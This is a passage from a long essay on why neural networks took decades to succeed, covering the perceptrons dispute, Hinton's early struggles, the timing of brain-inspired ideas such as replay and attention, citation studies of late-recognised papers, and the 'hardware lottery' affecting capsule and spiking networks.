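Olazaran concludes that the step from Minsky and Papert's proofs to the rejection of neural networks was social rather than logical. Supporters of the rival approach, symbolic AI, which programs a computer to manipulate symbols according to rules, had the big grants and the best access to computers, and they needed neural networks to look like a failure. He repeats the argument in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). His method favours this answer from the start. He follows a school of sociology that always treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of winning, never the cause, so he could not have concluded that Minsky and Papert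 won because perceptrons didn't work. But his own interviews suggest that this was a large part of the reason. Nobody in the 1960s could train several layers, and two officials who had funded such research doubted that more money would have helped. One of them, Marshall Yovits, thought that a larger machine "would have been pointless".

Papert was not a neutral witness either, as he admits in an essay on The Daily Papert, a website devoted to his work. He compares the standard history, in which he has one of the main roles, to a fairy tale.

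The dispute mattered most in the United States. Olazaran lists researchers in Britain, Finland and Japan who worked on neural networks through the 1970s, including Fukushima. *Perceptrons* may have reduced American funding, but it did not stop Fukushima from developing the neocognitron.

### A believer with 64 kilobytes

In recollections recorded by the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton describes facing several obstacles at once after he began his doctorate there in 1972. Everyone except one colleague, David Willshaw, told him that neural networks were a waste of time and that Minsky and Papert had proved it. His supervisor, who had recently given up on neural networks himself, argued with him constantly. Hinton repeatedly asked for another six months to make his networks work, promising to switch to symbolic AI if he failed.

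He also had very limited computing resources. About forty researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory and a disk of perhaps two megabytes. The 7,291 handwritten digits that LeCun's group later trained on would have nearly filled that disk, at 256 points per digit and one byte per point. Hinton's first neural network took hours to run.

He also didn't know how to train the middle layers, so he specified by hand what every group of units should do at each moment. Werbos was writing up a method for training them in Massachusetts at about the same time, for professors who didn't think it important. If the two men had met in 1973, backpropagation might have entered the field a decade earlier. It would have done little to help networks recognise photographs, since neither man had a computer that could train a network on them.

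One doubt of the period seems particularly poorly founded. Critics believed that training by small steps would leave a network stuck in a local optimum, a setting where every small change makes the error worse although a much better setting exists elsewhere. Minsky told Olazaran that this was one of his reasons for doubting backpropagation. According to Hinton, people repeated this claim for many years without running the obvious check of how a trained network's error curves in each direction. If the error still falls in some direction, the network hasn't reached a local optimum. Hinton has a side in this argument, but researchers could have run the check on a small network with the computers they had.

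### Reading cheques while vision research went elsewhere

Ignorance can't explain what happened to convolutional networks after 1989, because anyone working on image recognition could have known about them. LeCun's group published its results, banks bought the technology, and A History of AI, an unsigned blog, reports that it processed millions of cheques a day.

Most researchers preferred to combine hand-designed features with support vector machines. A researcher first wrote a program to measure things that seemed likely to matter, such as the directions of edges in each part of a picture. The support vector machine then looked for the boundary between two classes that left the widest possible gap to the nearest examples on either side. This calculation has a single best answer, which the program can reach from any starting values. It also works well with a few thousand examples, which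 was all that most researchers had. Neural networks were slow to train, sensitive to small changes in their settings and needed a lot of data, so choosing the support vector machine for photographs in 1998 was sensible.

By 2008 a preference had become a settled opinion. The Understanding AI history describes a computer science course at Princeton that autumn, which gave its writer the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Support vector machines won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, but no team entered a deep neural network, so those results gave no evidence of how one would have done. Li, who ran the contest, recalled that most people saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact".

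There was evidence to the contrary by then. The Swiss group's convolutional network won a Chinese handwriting contest in May 2011 and a traffic-sign contest that August. By Schmidhuber's account, it misclassified 0.56% of the traffic signs, while an entry from LeCun's team, which also used convolutional networks, misclassified 1.69%. The best method without a neural network misclassified about 3.4%. In 2012 the Swiss network won two more contests, one on dividing images into their parts and one on detecting signs of cancer in medical images. The group's program trained deep convolutional networks about 60 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor.

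These results come from the winning laboratory's own page, and a sceptic in 2011 could have discounted them. Traffic signs have standard shapes and colours, and convolutional networks had been good at handwriting since 1989. Neither contest showed that the networks could tell a thousand kinds of object apart in ordinary photographs. A curious vision researcher would still have wanted to try that, and by 2011 the ImageNet pictures were available and the necessary graphics cards cost a few hundred dollars each.

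Stories of rejected papers are harder to judge as evidence. The leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks, but it published the Swiss group's paper in July 2012, three months before AlexNet's victory. Two decisions are too few to show a pattern. A better test would compare acceptance rates for neural-network papers and other papers of similar quality during the 2000s, but the records needed are mostly confidential.

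### How fast the field changed its mind

Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep network in the ImageNet contest, in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. Within months of the 2012 result, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up. Speech recognition changed a little more slowly. In 2009 two of Hinton's students built a network that did one part of speech recognition slightly better than the established technology, and Google had put it into Android phones by 2012.

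This quick change is evidence against blaming the delay on stubbornness. People who had spent their careers designing features gave them up within about a year, once a neural network beat them on a test they respected. It is also evidence against the view that the field was still waiting for hardware. The teams that switched in 2013 could have bought suitable cards in 2010 and used the same photographs, but they didn't because they expected a neural network to fail. Disbelief alone therefore probably accounts for about two years of the delay, from 2010 to 2012, though some of that time would have gone on building and tuning the network anyway, and dropout appeared only in 2012.

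### Money follows belief

Two years out of twenty-three is a small share, but calculating it this way means taking everyone's budget as given. Sponsors buy more computing power and data for ideas they believe in. Doubt could have kept neural-network researchers on small machines, where their networks gave poor results, which would then have justified the doubt. A later historian would see slow computers behind every failure and blame the computers. This is the most serious objection to the readiness explanation.

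Some of the historical record fits the view that researchers knew about neural networks and rejected them. Olazaran reports that symbolic AI researchers at a few ARPA-funded centres, including MIT and Stanford, monopolised access to computers in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year, $850 million computing project emphasising AI programs that reason from stored knowledge, and the American and British governments responded with their own programmes. AI had plenty of funding, but little of it went to neural networks.

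The formula that converts better methods into years also works for budgets if the gain is replaced by the ratio of the larger budget to the smaller one. Krizhevsky's two cards cost about $1,000. A sponsor willing to spend $100,000 on hardware, an ordinary sum for a research grant, could have bought the same computation 6.6 doublings earlier. That is 10 to 13 years with a doubling time of 18 months to two years, or five and a half years with the ten-month doubling of graphics-card speed between 2005 and 2012. The sponsor could have paid for AlexNet's arithmetic somewhere between 1999 and 2006. This estimate is generous, because a hundred cheap machines never deliver a hundred times the speed of one.

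Before about 1997, however, no machine could have trained AlexNet in a reasonable time, whatever the budget. That covers roughly the first eight of the 23 years between LeCun's digit network and AlexNet. For the next twelve, until about 2009, only a sponsor with far more money and conviction than a university group could have done it, and the sponsor would have had to pay for the photographs too. In the last three years, a group that believed in the idea could have done it on an ordinary grant. Whether the middle period, about half of the total, counts as a lack of readiness or a lack of belief depends on how much we think a reasonable believer would have spent.

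### Were the doubters being reasonable?

Some people argue that the doubters judged fairly on the evidence that small machines could produce. Hinton makes one of the better arguments for this. In the University of Edinburgh interview, he recalls the British debate of 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that badly damaged AI research in the country. He thinks both sides assumed that computers might become a hundred or even a thousand times faster, but not a million times, and that this was a plausible assumption then. The graphics cards of 2012 were about 1.5 million times faster than a workstation of 1989. Someone who expected a thousandfold improvement would have been right to conclude that large networks would stay out of reach.

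A reader commenting on the online essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that engineers could have built special-purpose circuit boards for neural networks twenty years early, but at an unaffordable price. A parallel machine costs more because it needs many copies of the small patch of silicon that an ordinary processor reuses for every calculation.

Sponsors also hear the same plea from everybody. Denicoff told Olazaran that researchers had often assured him they would have succeeded with "just one more million dollars". Hinton's record shows how hard it is to tell who is right. He asked for six months at a time for an idea that took several decades, and he now describes Boltzmann machines, one of his main contributions, as "a great idea that never worked that well". A funder in 1985 who backed everything Hinton believed in would have paid for both. Histories are mostly written about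 the stubborn researchers who turned out to be right.

A commenter on the Understanding AI article goes too far in arguing that the conventional wisdom was correct because the separate components of AlexNet didn't work until someone combined them. Experiments on small machines could show that neural networks did worse than other methods at the time, but not that they would still do worse with a thousand times more data and computation. Many doubters claimed both. They could have partly tested the second claim with little computation, by measuring how quickly each method's errors fell as the training set grew.

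People who believe in a different idea can also supply the missing input. Nvidia spent billions of dollars on CUDA in the hope of selling chips for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors disliked the plan, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. In 2009, Hinton wrote to Nvidia that he had just told a thousand researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one. The company refused. Opinions of neural networks had almost nothing to do with the development of the hardware that made AlexNet affordable, and a more enthusiastic field might not have got it any sooner.

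### Late recognition in other sciences

AI is not unusual in taking up ideas late. Bibliometricians, who study science by counting citations, call a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular a Sleeping Beauty. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22 million papers for this pattern. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and added up how far the real count fell below the line:

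B = sum over the years up to the peak of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. A paper with no citations for twenty years and then 100 in the following year scores 950. If it had received 10 citations a year before the same peak, it would score about 86. The first score would place it among the 1,000 most delayed of the 22 million papers, and the second would still place it in the top 1%.

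Ke and colleagues found a continuous range from normal to delayed papers, with no gap between them. The fifteen papers that scored highest for delay waited between 46 and 101 years, with a median of 67. One of them, a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, began to attract wide attention in 2007, soon after physicists learned to isolate graphene, a single layer of graphite. Another, by Einstein and two colleagues, waited from 1935 to 1994, so a famous name doesn't guarantee attention. These papers were chosen because they were extreme, so they don't show how long papers typically wait.

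For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. Backpropagation also moved between fields, from control theory and the study of rounding errors into neural networks. The convolutional network did not, since the computer scientists who ignored it worked in areas close to those of the people who used it. Citations also don't reliably show when a technique was in use. By this measure, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis "awoke" in 2002, but statisticians had been using the technique for decades.

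Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being noticed declines rapidly as the years of neglect add up. That general pattern would have supported a sponsor who, in 2005, bet against convolutional networks, a method from 1989 that most vision researchers had dropped. But convolutional networks were far from deeply neglected, since banks had used a working product based on them.

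More than half of the late-recognised papers that van Raan found in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were about applications. He and a colleague checked when patents first cited such papers, and *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) summarises their finding that the wait had been getting shorter in recent years. Patent citations are a crude measure of when research is put to use, because inventors often leave out the science they used. In surveys, 30% to 65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on research cited no scientific paper.

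## Were other ideas from the brain adopted at the same time?

To tell whether ideas from the brain spread slowly or had to wait for machines, we need to compare several ideas of different ages. If ideas take a typical time to spread, each should reach leading systems about that long after its publication, so older ideas should arrive first. If adoption depended on hardware, ideas of very different ages should arrive together, once suitable machines were on sale.

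### Seven ideas and their dates

Besides the local receptive fields and pooling of the convolutional network, six ideas have a dated biological finding to compare with. Rectification follows from the fact that a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, so it stays silent until its input passes a threshold. In divisive normalization, the activity of a neuron's neighbours divides its response:

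response = D / (σ + sum of D over the cell and its neighbours)

Here D is the input driving a cell and σ is a constant. If σ is 10, a cell with a drive of 10 and silent neighbours responds at 0.5. If the neighbours' drives add up to 80, its response falls to 0.1.

Experience replay means learning again from stored experience. Temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. Attention concentrates processing on part of the input. Grid cells are neurons in a region next to the hippocampus. As an animal moves, each grid cell fires at places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor.

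| Idea | Finding | First use in machine learning | First leading system | Years from finding to leading system | Was the brain the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local receptive fields and pooling | 1962 | 1980, neocognitron | 2012, AlexNet | 50 | Yes |
| Rectification | 1959 or earlier | 1969, Fukushima | 2012, AlexNet | 53 | Probably at first, less so in its revival |
| Divisive normalization | 1992 | About 2009 | 2012, AlexNet | 20 | Yes |
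| Experience replay | 1989 | 1991, Lin | 2013, Atari player | 24 | Probably not |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1972 | 1984 | About 1993, TD-Gammon | 21 | Yes, through animal behaviour |
| Attention | 1985 | 2010 | 2017, Transformer | 32 | Loosely at most |
| Grid codes | 2005 | 2018 | None yet | – | Mostly a later comparison |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, trace non-linear units, normalization and pooling to Hubel and Wiesel's recordings of 1959. The usual reference for normalization is David Heeger's 1992 model of cells in the cat's visual cortex, so 1959 is too early. For rectification, 1959 is probably too late, since physiologists already knew that neurons have thresholds.

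### Replay in rats and in programs

In 1989 Pavlides and Winson recorded from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They either let the animal run through a cell's spot or kept it away, and cells that had been active during the exploration were also more active in the sleep that followed (*Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*). Wilson and McNaughton then recorded from 50 to 100 place cells at a time and found that pairs of cells that fired together while a rat foraged tended to do so again while it slept (*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*). Later work found that the cells fire in the same order as during the run, but in much faster bursts. *Replay in biological and artificial neural networks* (Kurth-Nelson and Dabney, 2019) reports that disrupting brain activity during these bursts impaired rodents' learning, while the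 same disruption mistimed by 200 milliseconds had no effect.

The computer version began with Long-Ji Lin at Carnegie Mellon University. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) presented experience replay as one of three ways to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) gave a fuller account. Lin's programs controlled a simulated creature that looked for food among obstacles and moving enemies. An experience consisted of a situation, an action, the next situation and the reward. Existing methods learned from each experience once and threw it away, which Lin considered wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to obtain. His programs kept the latest 100 sequences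 and replayed them backwards, so that credit for a reward at the end reached the earlier steps sooner.

DeepMind, a London AI company, made the method famous. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network to play seven video games from the pixels on the screen. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves that estimate towards

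r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At each step the program added its latest experience to a memory of the last million and trained on 32 experiences drawn at random.

Mnih and colleagues used replay partly to get more learning from each experience, as Lin had, but they also needed it to keep the network stable. Successive screens are almost identical, and backpropagation works badly on long runs of similar examples. The network's own choices also determine what it sees next. A program that currently prefers to move left will learn mostly from the left side of the screen, which can reinforce its errors. Training on random draws from a long memory reduces both problems. The program beat all earlier learning methods on six of the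 seven games and a human expert on three. A later version beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that this version performed far worse without replay.

### Was the brain really the source?

DeepMind's researchers have given different accounts of where replay came from. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues cited only Lin for it and justified it on statistical grounds. Two years later Kumaran and Hassabis called it "neurobiologically inspired", and in 2017 Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact had "directly inspired" it. By 2019 Kurth-Nelson and Dabney described discoveries made "in parallel".

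The dates rule out some of these stories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) gives Wilson and McNaughton's 1994 finding as an inspiration for replay, but Lin had published the method in 1991. He could have known about the 1989 experiment, but his 1992 reference list contains nothing on the hippocampus, and he said he used replay to avoid wasting data.

Secondary accounts have also made Lin's purpose less clear. *Replay in Deep Learning* (2021) describes replay in reinforcement learning as inspired by the brain, then credits Lin with a way to create statistically independent batches of data. Lin replayed whole sequences in backward order, so independence can hardly have been his main concern, though it was a concern in 2013.

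Neuroscience may still have influenced DeepMind's choice. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus before he co-founded the company, and he and his colleagues argue that neuroscience can validate existing methods as well as suggest new ones, because more engineering effort on a method is likely to be worthwhile if the brain uses something similar. A neuroscientist might have picked Lin's old technique from the literature for this reason. The 2013 argument for replay doesn't depend on evidence from rats, though, and *Learning offline* (2021) calls replay an example of convergence between biological and artificial networks. Convergence is probably the best description of Lin's work, but the evidence doesn't settle whether research on the hippocampus encouraged DeepMind to revive it.

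Temporal-difference learning has a similar history. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 1997 study of neural activity among the inspirations for reinforcement learning, but by then a program using the method already played backgammon at expert level. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* treats the method's link to dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain, as a later convergence. The evidence for an influence from animal psychology is much stronger. Hassabis and colleagues point to experiments in which an animal comes to value one signal because it predicts another signal, before any reward arrives. Temporal-difference methods explain this effect naturally, and early work on them cited it.

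Experts also trace the same method to different parts of biology. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* credits pooling to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, and dropout to synapses that fail to transmit. Hassabis and colleagues credit pooling to complex cells and dropout to the randomness of neural firing. Fukushima's own account supports them on pooling, because he wrote that he modelled his C-cells on complex cells. It is easy to find something in the brain that resembles a successful method, so without such a record the resemblance may not show where the method came from.

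Attention is the hardest case to judge. In the version that Hassabis and colleagues trace to vision research, a network processes one region of an image after another, much as the eye does. The Transformer instead calculates how strongly each word in a passage relates to every other word. The Transmitter argues that most cognitive neuroscientists wouldn't call this attention and that the arithmetic would be awkward for neurons to carry out. Zador and colleagues, who want more investment in research that joins the two fields, claim only that attention-based networks were "loosely inspired" by the brain. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* finds the closest match between the fields in visual attention, which is not the kind that made the Transformer successful.

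The convolutional network has the strongest case for a biological origin, though *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link* adds that signal processing also contributed. Later biological evidence gives some support to the part of the design that Fukushima had to assume. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's optic lobe as a nearly literal convolutional network, with the same types of cell repeated across a regular lattice. However, the fly's connections don't seem to be learned from visual experience, so the resemblance doesn't extend to training.

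### Do the arrival dates cluster?

The first four ideas in the table come from findings dated between 1959 and 1992, and all four reached a leading system in 2012 or 2013. The average lag was about 37 years. If each idea had taken that long, rectification would have arrived in 1996, local receptive fields and pooling in 1999, replay in 2026 and normalization in 2029. The actual dates fit a common trigger much better than a fixed delay.

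The other three ideas weaken the pattern. Temporal-difference learning arrived about twenty years early, in TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself and competed with the best human players. Attention helped with translation by 2014 but did not become central to a leading design until 2017. No leading system is known to depend on grid codes, although in 2018 a DeepMind group trained a network to keep track of its own position, and some of its units developed grid-like responses that nobody had designed.

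Splitting each lag at the first program is more informative. The waits from finding to first program were 10, 12, 13, 17, 18 and 25 years, leaving out replay, whose inventor probably didn't use the biological finding. The waits from first program to leading system, including replay, were 3, 7, 9, 22, 32 and 43 years. Slow spread therefore describes the move from biology to computing fairly well, and readiness better explains what happened afterwards. The dates are too uncertain for more than a rough comparison. For example, counting from the late-1990s programs that picked out the striking parts of an image would cut the first wait for attention from 25 years to 13.

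### How many independent arrivals were there?

Three of the four clustered ideas arrived in the same program, so the four ideas count as only two independent arrivals. If an arrival were equally likely in any year from 1990 to 2020, the chance of it falling in the seven years from 2009 to 2015 would be 7/31, or about 23%. The chance of four independent arrivals all falling in that window would be 0.3%, which would be strong evidence of a common cause. For two programs the chance is 5%, and even that overstates the evidence because we chose the window after seeing the dates.

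The two programs weren't independent either, so the cluster may be one breakthrough and its first imitation. Mnih and colleagues wrote that recent successes in vision and speech motivated their approach, and they took their graphics-card code for convolution from AlexNet. They cropped the game screens to squares only because that code required it. Mnih had just finished a doctorate at Toronto, where AlexNet was built, and Kavukcuoglu had worked with LeCun on a 2009 study of rectified units.

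The answer also depends on what counts as a leading system. If the cheque readers of the 1990s count, local receptive fields and pooling were adopted too early to belong to the cluster.

### Graphics cards or AlexNet's example?

The Atari player needed much less computation than AlexNet, so its date can help to separate the effect of hardware from the effect of confidence. Its network had about three million connections, counting each use of a shared connection. At six FLOP per connection for training, plus two for evaluating the next screen, one example takes about 24 million FLOP and an update with 32 examples takes about 760 million. The program trained on ten million frames of each game. That means between 2.5 and 10 million updates, depending on whether the total includes the frames that the program skipped. The lower figure gives

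2.5 × 10⁶ updates × 7.6 × 10⁸ FLOP ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

and the higher one gives four times as much. AlexNet took 65 to 260 times more. The Nvidia card of 2005, at the 1.4 billion FLOP per second it achieved on a digit network, could have trained the player on one game in sixteen days to two months. The memory of a million screens, each 84 by 84 points, takes about seven gigabytes at one byte per point, which was a lot in 2005 but possible on a server.

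Hardware therefore explains why Lin couldn't have built the Atari player in 1992, when a workstation like LeCun's Sun would have needed at least 86 years per game. It doesn't explain the wait from about 2006 to 2013. Mnih and colleagues write that researchers were discouraged when attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many decided that backgammon was a special case. Theorists then showed that combining Q-learning with non-linear networks could make the estimates diverge, and most of the field moved to simpler linear methods with better guarantees. These doubts were well founded, but replay, in print since 1991, dealt with much of the instability in practice.

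Some researchers kept trying. In 2005 Martin Riedmiller, later a member of the Atari team, published a method that trained a network on stored experience, but every update had to process all of it. The shared collection of Atari games, one of the six datasets in Wissner-Gross's essay for Edge, was also new in 2013, so disbelief can't fully explain the seven-year gap.

But AlexNet's example can't explain the start of the cluster, because the speech networks of 2009 and the Swiss group's contest wins of 2011 came first. Most plausibly, cheap graphics cards started the run of successes, and confidence then led researchers to take on problems they could have afforded to work on several years earlier.

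### Cases that would decide it

Old methods that need heavy computation but are unrelated to neural networks would be a good control. Molecular simulation and oil exploration both moved to graphics cards, and neither depended on the success of neural networks. If long-neglected methods in those fields also succeeded between 2009 and 2015, hardware was probably the common cause.

If only computing power mattered, ideas from the brain that add almost no arithmetic should have reached AI well before those that need much more computation. Rectified units took 43 years to be adopted despite adding little arithmetic, but they don't test this cleanly because they are most useful in deep networks, which needed a lot of computation. A better test would be an idea that improves even a network small enough for a 1990 workstation.

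Someone could also rerun the Atari experiment with the computing speed and memory available in 2005 and the older tanh units. If the program still learned to play, a lack of hardware could not have delayed the use of replay after that date.

All the ideas in the table except grid codes succeeded, which biases the sample. A fairer study would fix the list in advance, for example by taking every mechanism in a 1990 neuroscience textbook, and follow each one to the present. Many would have no arrival date. Zador and colleagues report that networks of spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, still had no "killer application" in 2022. Hassabis and colleagues describe other ideas that got as far as a working program, including a 2017 method that protects old skills by slowing changes to the connections that matter most for them. It was inspired by the way some synapses resist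 change after learning. For such cases we know only that the lag is at least the time elapsed so far, which for grid codes is 21 years in 2026. Leaving them out makes the typical lag look shorter than it is and favours ideas that happened to suit the networks that succeeded in 2012.

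## How does hardware decide which ideas get used?

Spiking networks may lack a leading application because they are a poor idea, or because nobody has had a machine that runs them well. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Designs for learning systems differ in the kind of arithmetic they need and in how much data they move between processor and memory. Hardware handles some combinations much faster than others. When a design suits the hardware, researchers can train it at a useful size, and good results bring in more users, better software and eventually custom chips. When a design suits the hardware badly, researchers can try it only on small problems, where it looks mediocre, so they drop it and regard it as a failure, although nobody has compared the two designs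 on equal terms.

### Moving numbers and multiplying them

Engineers call the narrow channel between an ordinary processor and its memory the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Zador, Fellous and colleagues write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that moving data uses far more energy than the arithmetic.

It also takes time. Slides from Hot Chips (2019), a conference for chip designers, describe a Google circuit board for neural networks that can do 180 trillion FLOP per second but can move only 2,400 gigabytes per second to and from its main memory. At four bytes per number, that is 600 billion numbers per second. To stay busy, the board has to do

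180 trillion ÷ 600 billion = 300

operations for every number it moves.

Such a board is slow at adding two long lists of numbers. Each addition moves three numbers, two in and one out, so the board manages 200 billion additions per second, a 900th of its peak speed. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about two billion operations but moves only three million numbers. That is nearly 670 operations for each number moved, so the board can run close to full speed. An ordinary neural network layer is a multiplication of this kind. One table holds the connection strengths and the other holds the activity of the units for a whole batch of images, so the board can use each strength many times after fetching it once. GPUs suit neural networks for the same reason, and because the multiplications are independent, so thousands of them can run at once.

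According to Zador, Fellous and colleagues, only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. Suppose that a layer has a billion connections and that 0.1% of its input units are active. A program that multiplies everything does two billion operations per image, which takes the Google board about 11 microseconds. A program that skips the inactive units does a thousandth of the arithmetic, but it uses each connection strength only once, so the memory channel limits its speed. Fetching the million strengths it needs takes 1.7 microseconds, which makes it only about seven times faster. That is a best case, because scattered reads are slower than orderly ones. If 1% of the units were active, the program that multiplies everything would finish first.

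Engineering ideas have the same problem. Lavin (2024) measured how close several image networks come to a GPU's peak speed. The EfficientNet models reached 5 to 8% of it, and a network that Lavin redesigned to suit the chip reached 47 to 55%. EfficientNet-b0 needs 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, but if AlexNet ran at half of peak speed, which is only an assumption, EfficientNet-b0 would run only four to seven times faster. Lavin timed the networks while they classified images, so the penalty in training could be different.

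### Machines that suited something else

In Hooker's account of the neural network's "lost decades", chip makers had little reason to build specialized machines because ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. For most of that period, the next ordinary processor could erase a specialized chip's advantage. Developing a new chip now typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years.

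Hooker points to *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a collection of essays from the early 1980s, which argued from evidence about the brain that neural networks would need massively parallel computers. Cheap graphics cards made that parallelism practical about 25 years later.

Companies and governments built parallel machines in the meantime. Hooker lists the Connection Machine of 1985, the Ring Array Processor of 1989, SPACE of 1992 and Japan's ten-year computing project, and says they were designed for logic programming and so suited neural networks badly. She is probably wrong about the Ring Array Processor, which a group in Berkeley built for neural networks that recognised speech. Engineers also made chips specifically for neural networks, including an analogue one in 1991 and another in 1998. Hooker calls these promising but short-lived, because each revision required new custom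 silicon and no consumer market existed to pay for it. Graphics cards, by contrast, had a consumer market in gamers.

The Cray Y-MP worked on long rows of numbers at a time and handled matrix multiplication well, which weakens the idea that suitable hardware was missing, but hardly anyone working on neural networks could afford one. LeCun's group trained a network with several layers on a workstation in 1989, although Hooker writes that doing this on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible". Researchers lacked a machine that suited neural networks and was cheap because other people wanted it too.

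Machine translation followed a similar course. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recount in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that by 1997 researchers had described the encoder-decoder, in which one network reads a sentence and another writes the translation. Others revived it in 2013, once GPUs were in wide use for neural networks. Within about two years neural systems were sweeping the annual translation contests, and in 2016 Google switched its translation service to them. The encoder-decoder didn't come from a finding about the brain, yet it was revived only after 16 years, at almost the same time as AlexNet and the Atari player appeared. This is consistent with hardware being a common cause, though translation researchers had also seen neural networks succeed in vision and speech.

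### Software as a filter

Hooker thinks programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI were expected to master LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules. Writing a neural network in either was cumbersome, so most people working on networks used lower-level languages such as C++. A neural network toolbox for Matlab, a language built around tables of numbers, appeared in 1992, and the packages LUSH and Torch followed in 2002.

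"The Hardware Lottery" probably overstates how much programming languages held back neural networks. LUSH, which Yann LeCun helped write, is a dialect of LISP. LISP users mostly lacked fast routines for arithmetic on large tables, and a small, determined group could have written those. But the extra months of programming would still have discouraged a researcher who was only curious about neural networks. LeCun similarly argues that slow multiplication kept early researchers on binary units.

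Software matters more now because the fastest chips depend on it. Programmers reach a GPU's full speed mainly through kernels, short programs that specialists have tuned by hand for common operations such as matrix multiplication. A researcher who needs an uncommon operation has to tune a new kernel or build the operation out of existing ones.

### Capsule networks

Hinton and two colleagues published the capsule network in 2017 to fix two weaknesses of convolutional networks, which handle rotated objects badly and don't represent well how parts form a whole. Hinton has compared capsules to small columns of cells in the cortex, but the resemblance is loose, and the design draws at least as much on geometry.

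A capsule is a group of units whose outputs together form an arrow, or vector. The arrow's direction describes a part of an object, for example its angle and size, and its length gives the probability that the part is present. A probability can't exceed 1, so the network squashes each raw arrow s with the rule

v = |s|² / (1 + |s|²) × s / |s|

where |s| is the length of s. A raw length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, and a raw length of 3 becomes 0.9. The capsules for a nose and a mouth then each predict where the whole face should be. If their predictions agree, the network strengthens their links to the face capsule and repeats the calculation, usually a few times for every image. This process is called routing by agreement. The links are therefore different for each image, so the program can't fetch them once and use them for a whole batch.

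Barham and Isard reported in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that capsule network operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but not on GPUs or Google's own chips. They tried tools that write new kernels automatically, but even for an ordinary convolution, the resulting code could be eight times slower than a well-tuned kernel after an hour of searching. The best solution they found was to build capsules out of standard operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. They concluded that researchers face a "performance cliff" when they try calculations that nobody has previously marked as important.

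The evidence that slow hardware held back a good idea is weaker. Heinsen (2019), in *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains*, changed the routing method and reached a record 99.1% accuracy on smallNORB, a collection of small grey photographs of toys, with about a tenth of the training that earlier capsule networks had needed. Much of the computation was therefore due to the early methods, not the chips. The original capsule network also misclassified 10.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, when the best convolutional networks were already below 4%. CIFAR-10 is small enough that researchers could give capsules a fair trial even with slow kernels. Hooker takes no position on whether capsules are the future of computer vision. She uses them to show how hard it has become to try something unusual, and Barham and Isard's experience is good evidence for that.

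### Spiking networks

A spiking unit imitates a neuron more closely than the units in AlexNet do. It keeps a running total, v, which leaks away over time and grows when spikes arrive:

v ← λ · v + sum of the strengths of the connections that just carried a spike

where λ is a number below 1. When v passes a threshold, the unit sends out a spike and its total falls back. An incoming spike requires only an addition, and a silent connection requires nothing. *EdgeSpike* (2026) estimates that on a cheap microcontroller an addition of this kind takes 6.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 42 for the multiplication and addition in an ordinary network. A spiking network with the same connections therefore saves energy only if each unit sends fewer than about seven spikes per input.

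Engineers have built chips for spiking neural networks, with small blocks of memory beside each of many simple processors. The University of Manchester unveiled one, SpiNNaker, in January 2012, nine months before AlexNet's victory, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has 152 processors on a chip. Intel's Loihi 2 can hold a million spiking units and has 128 megabytes of memory.

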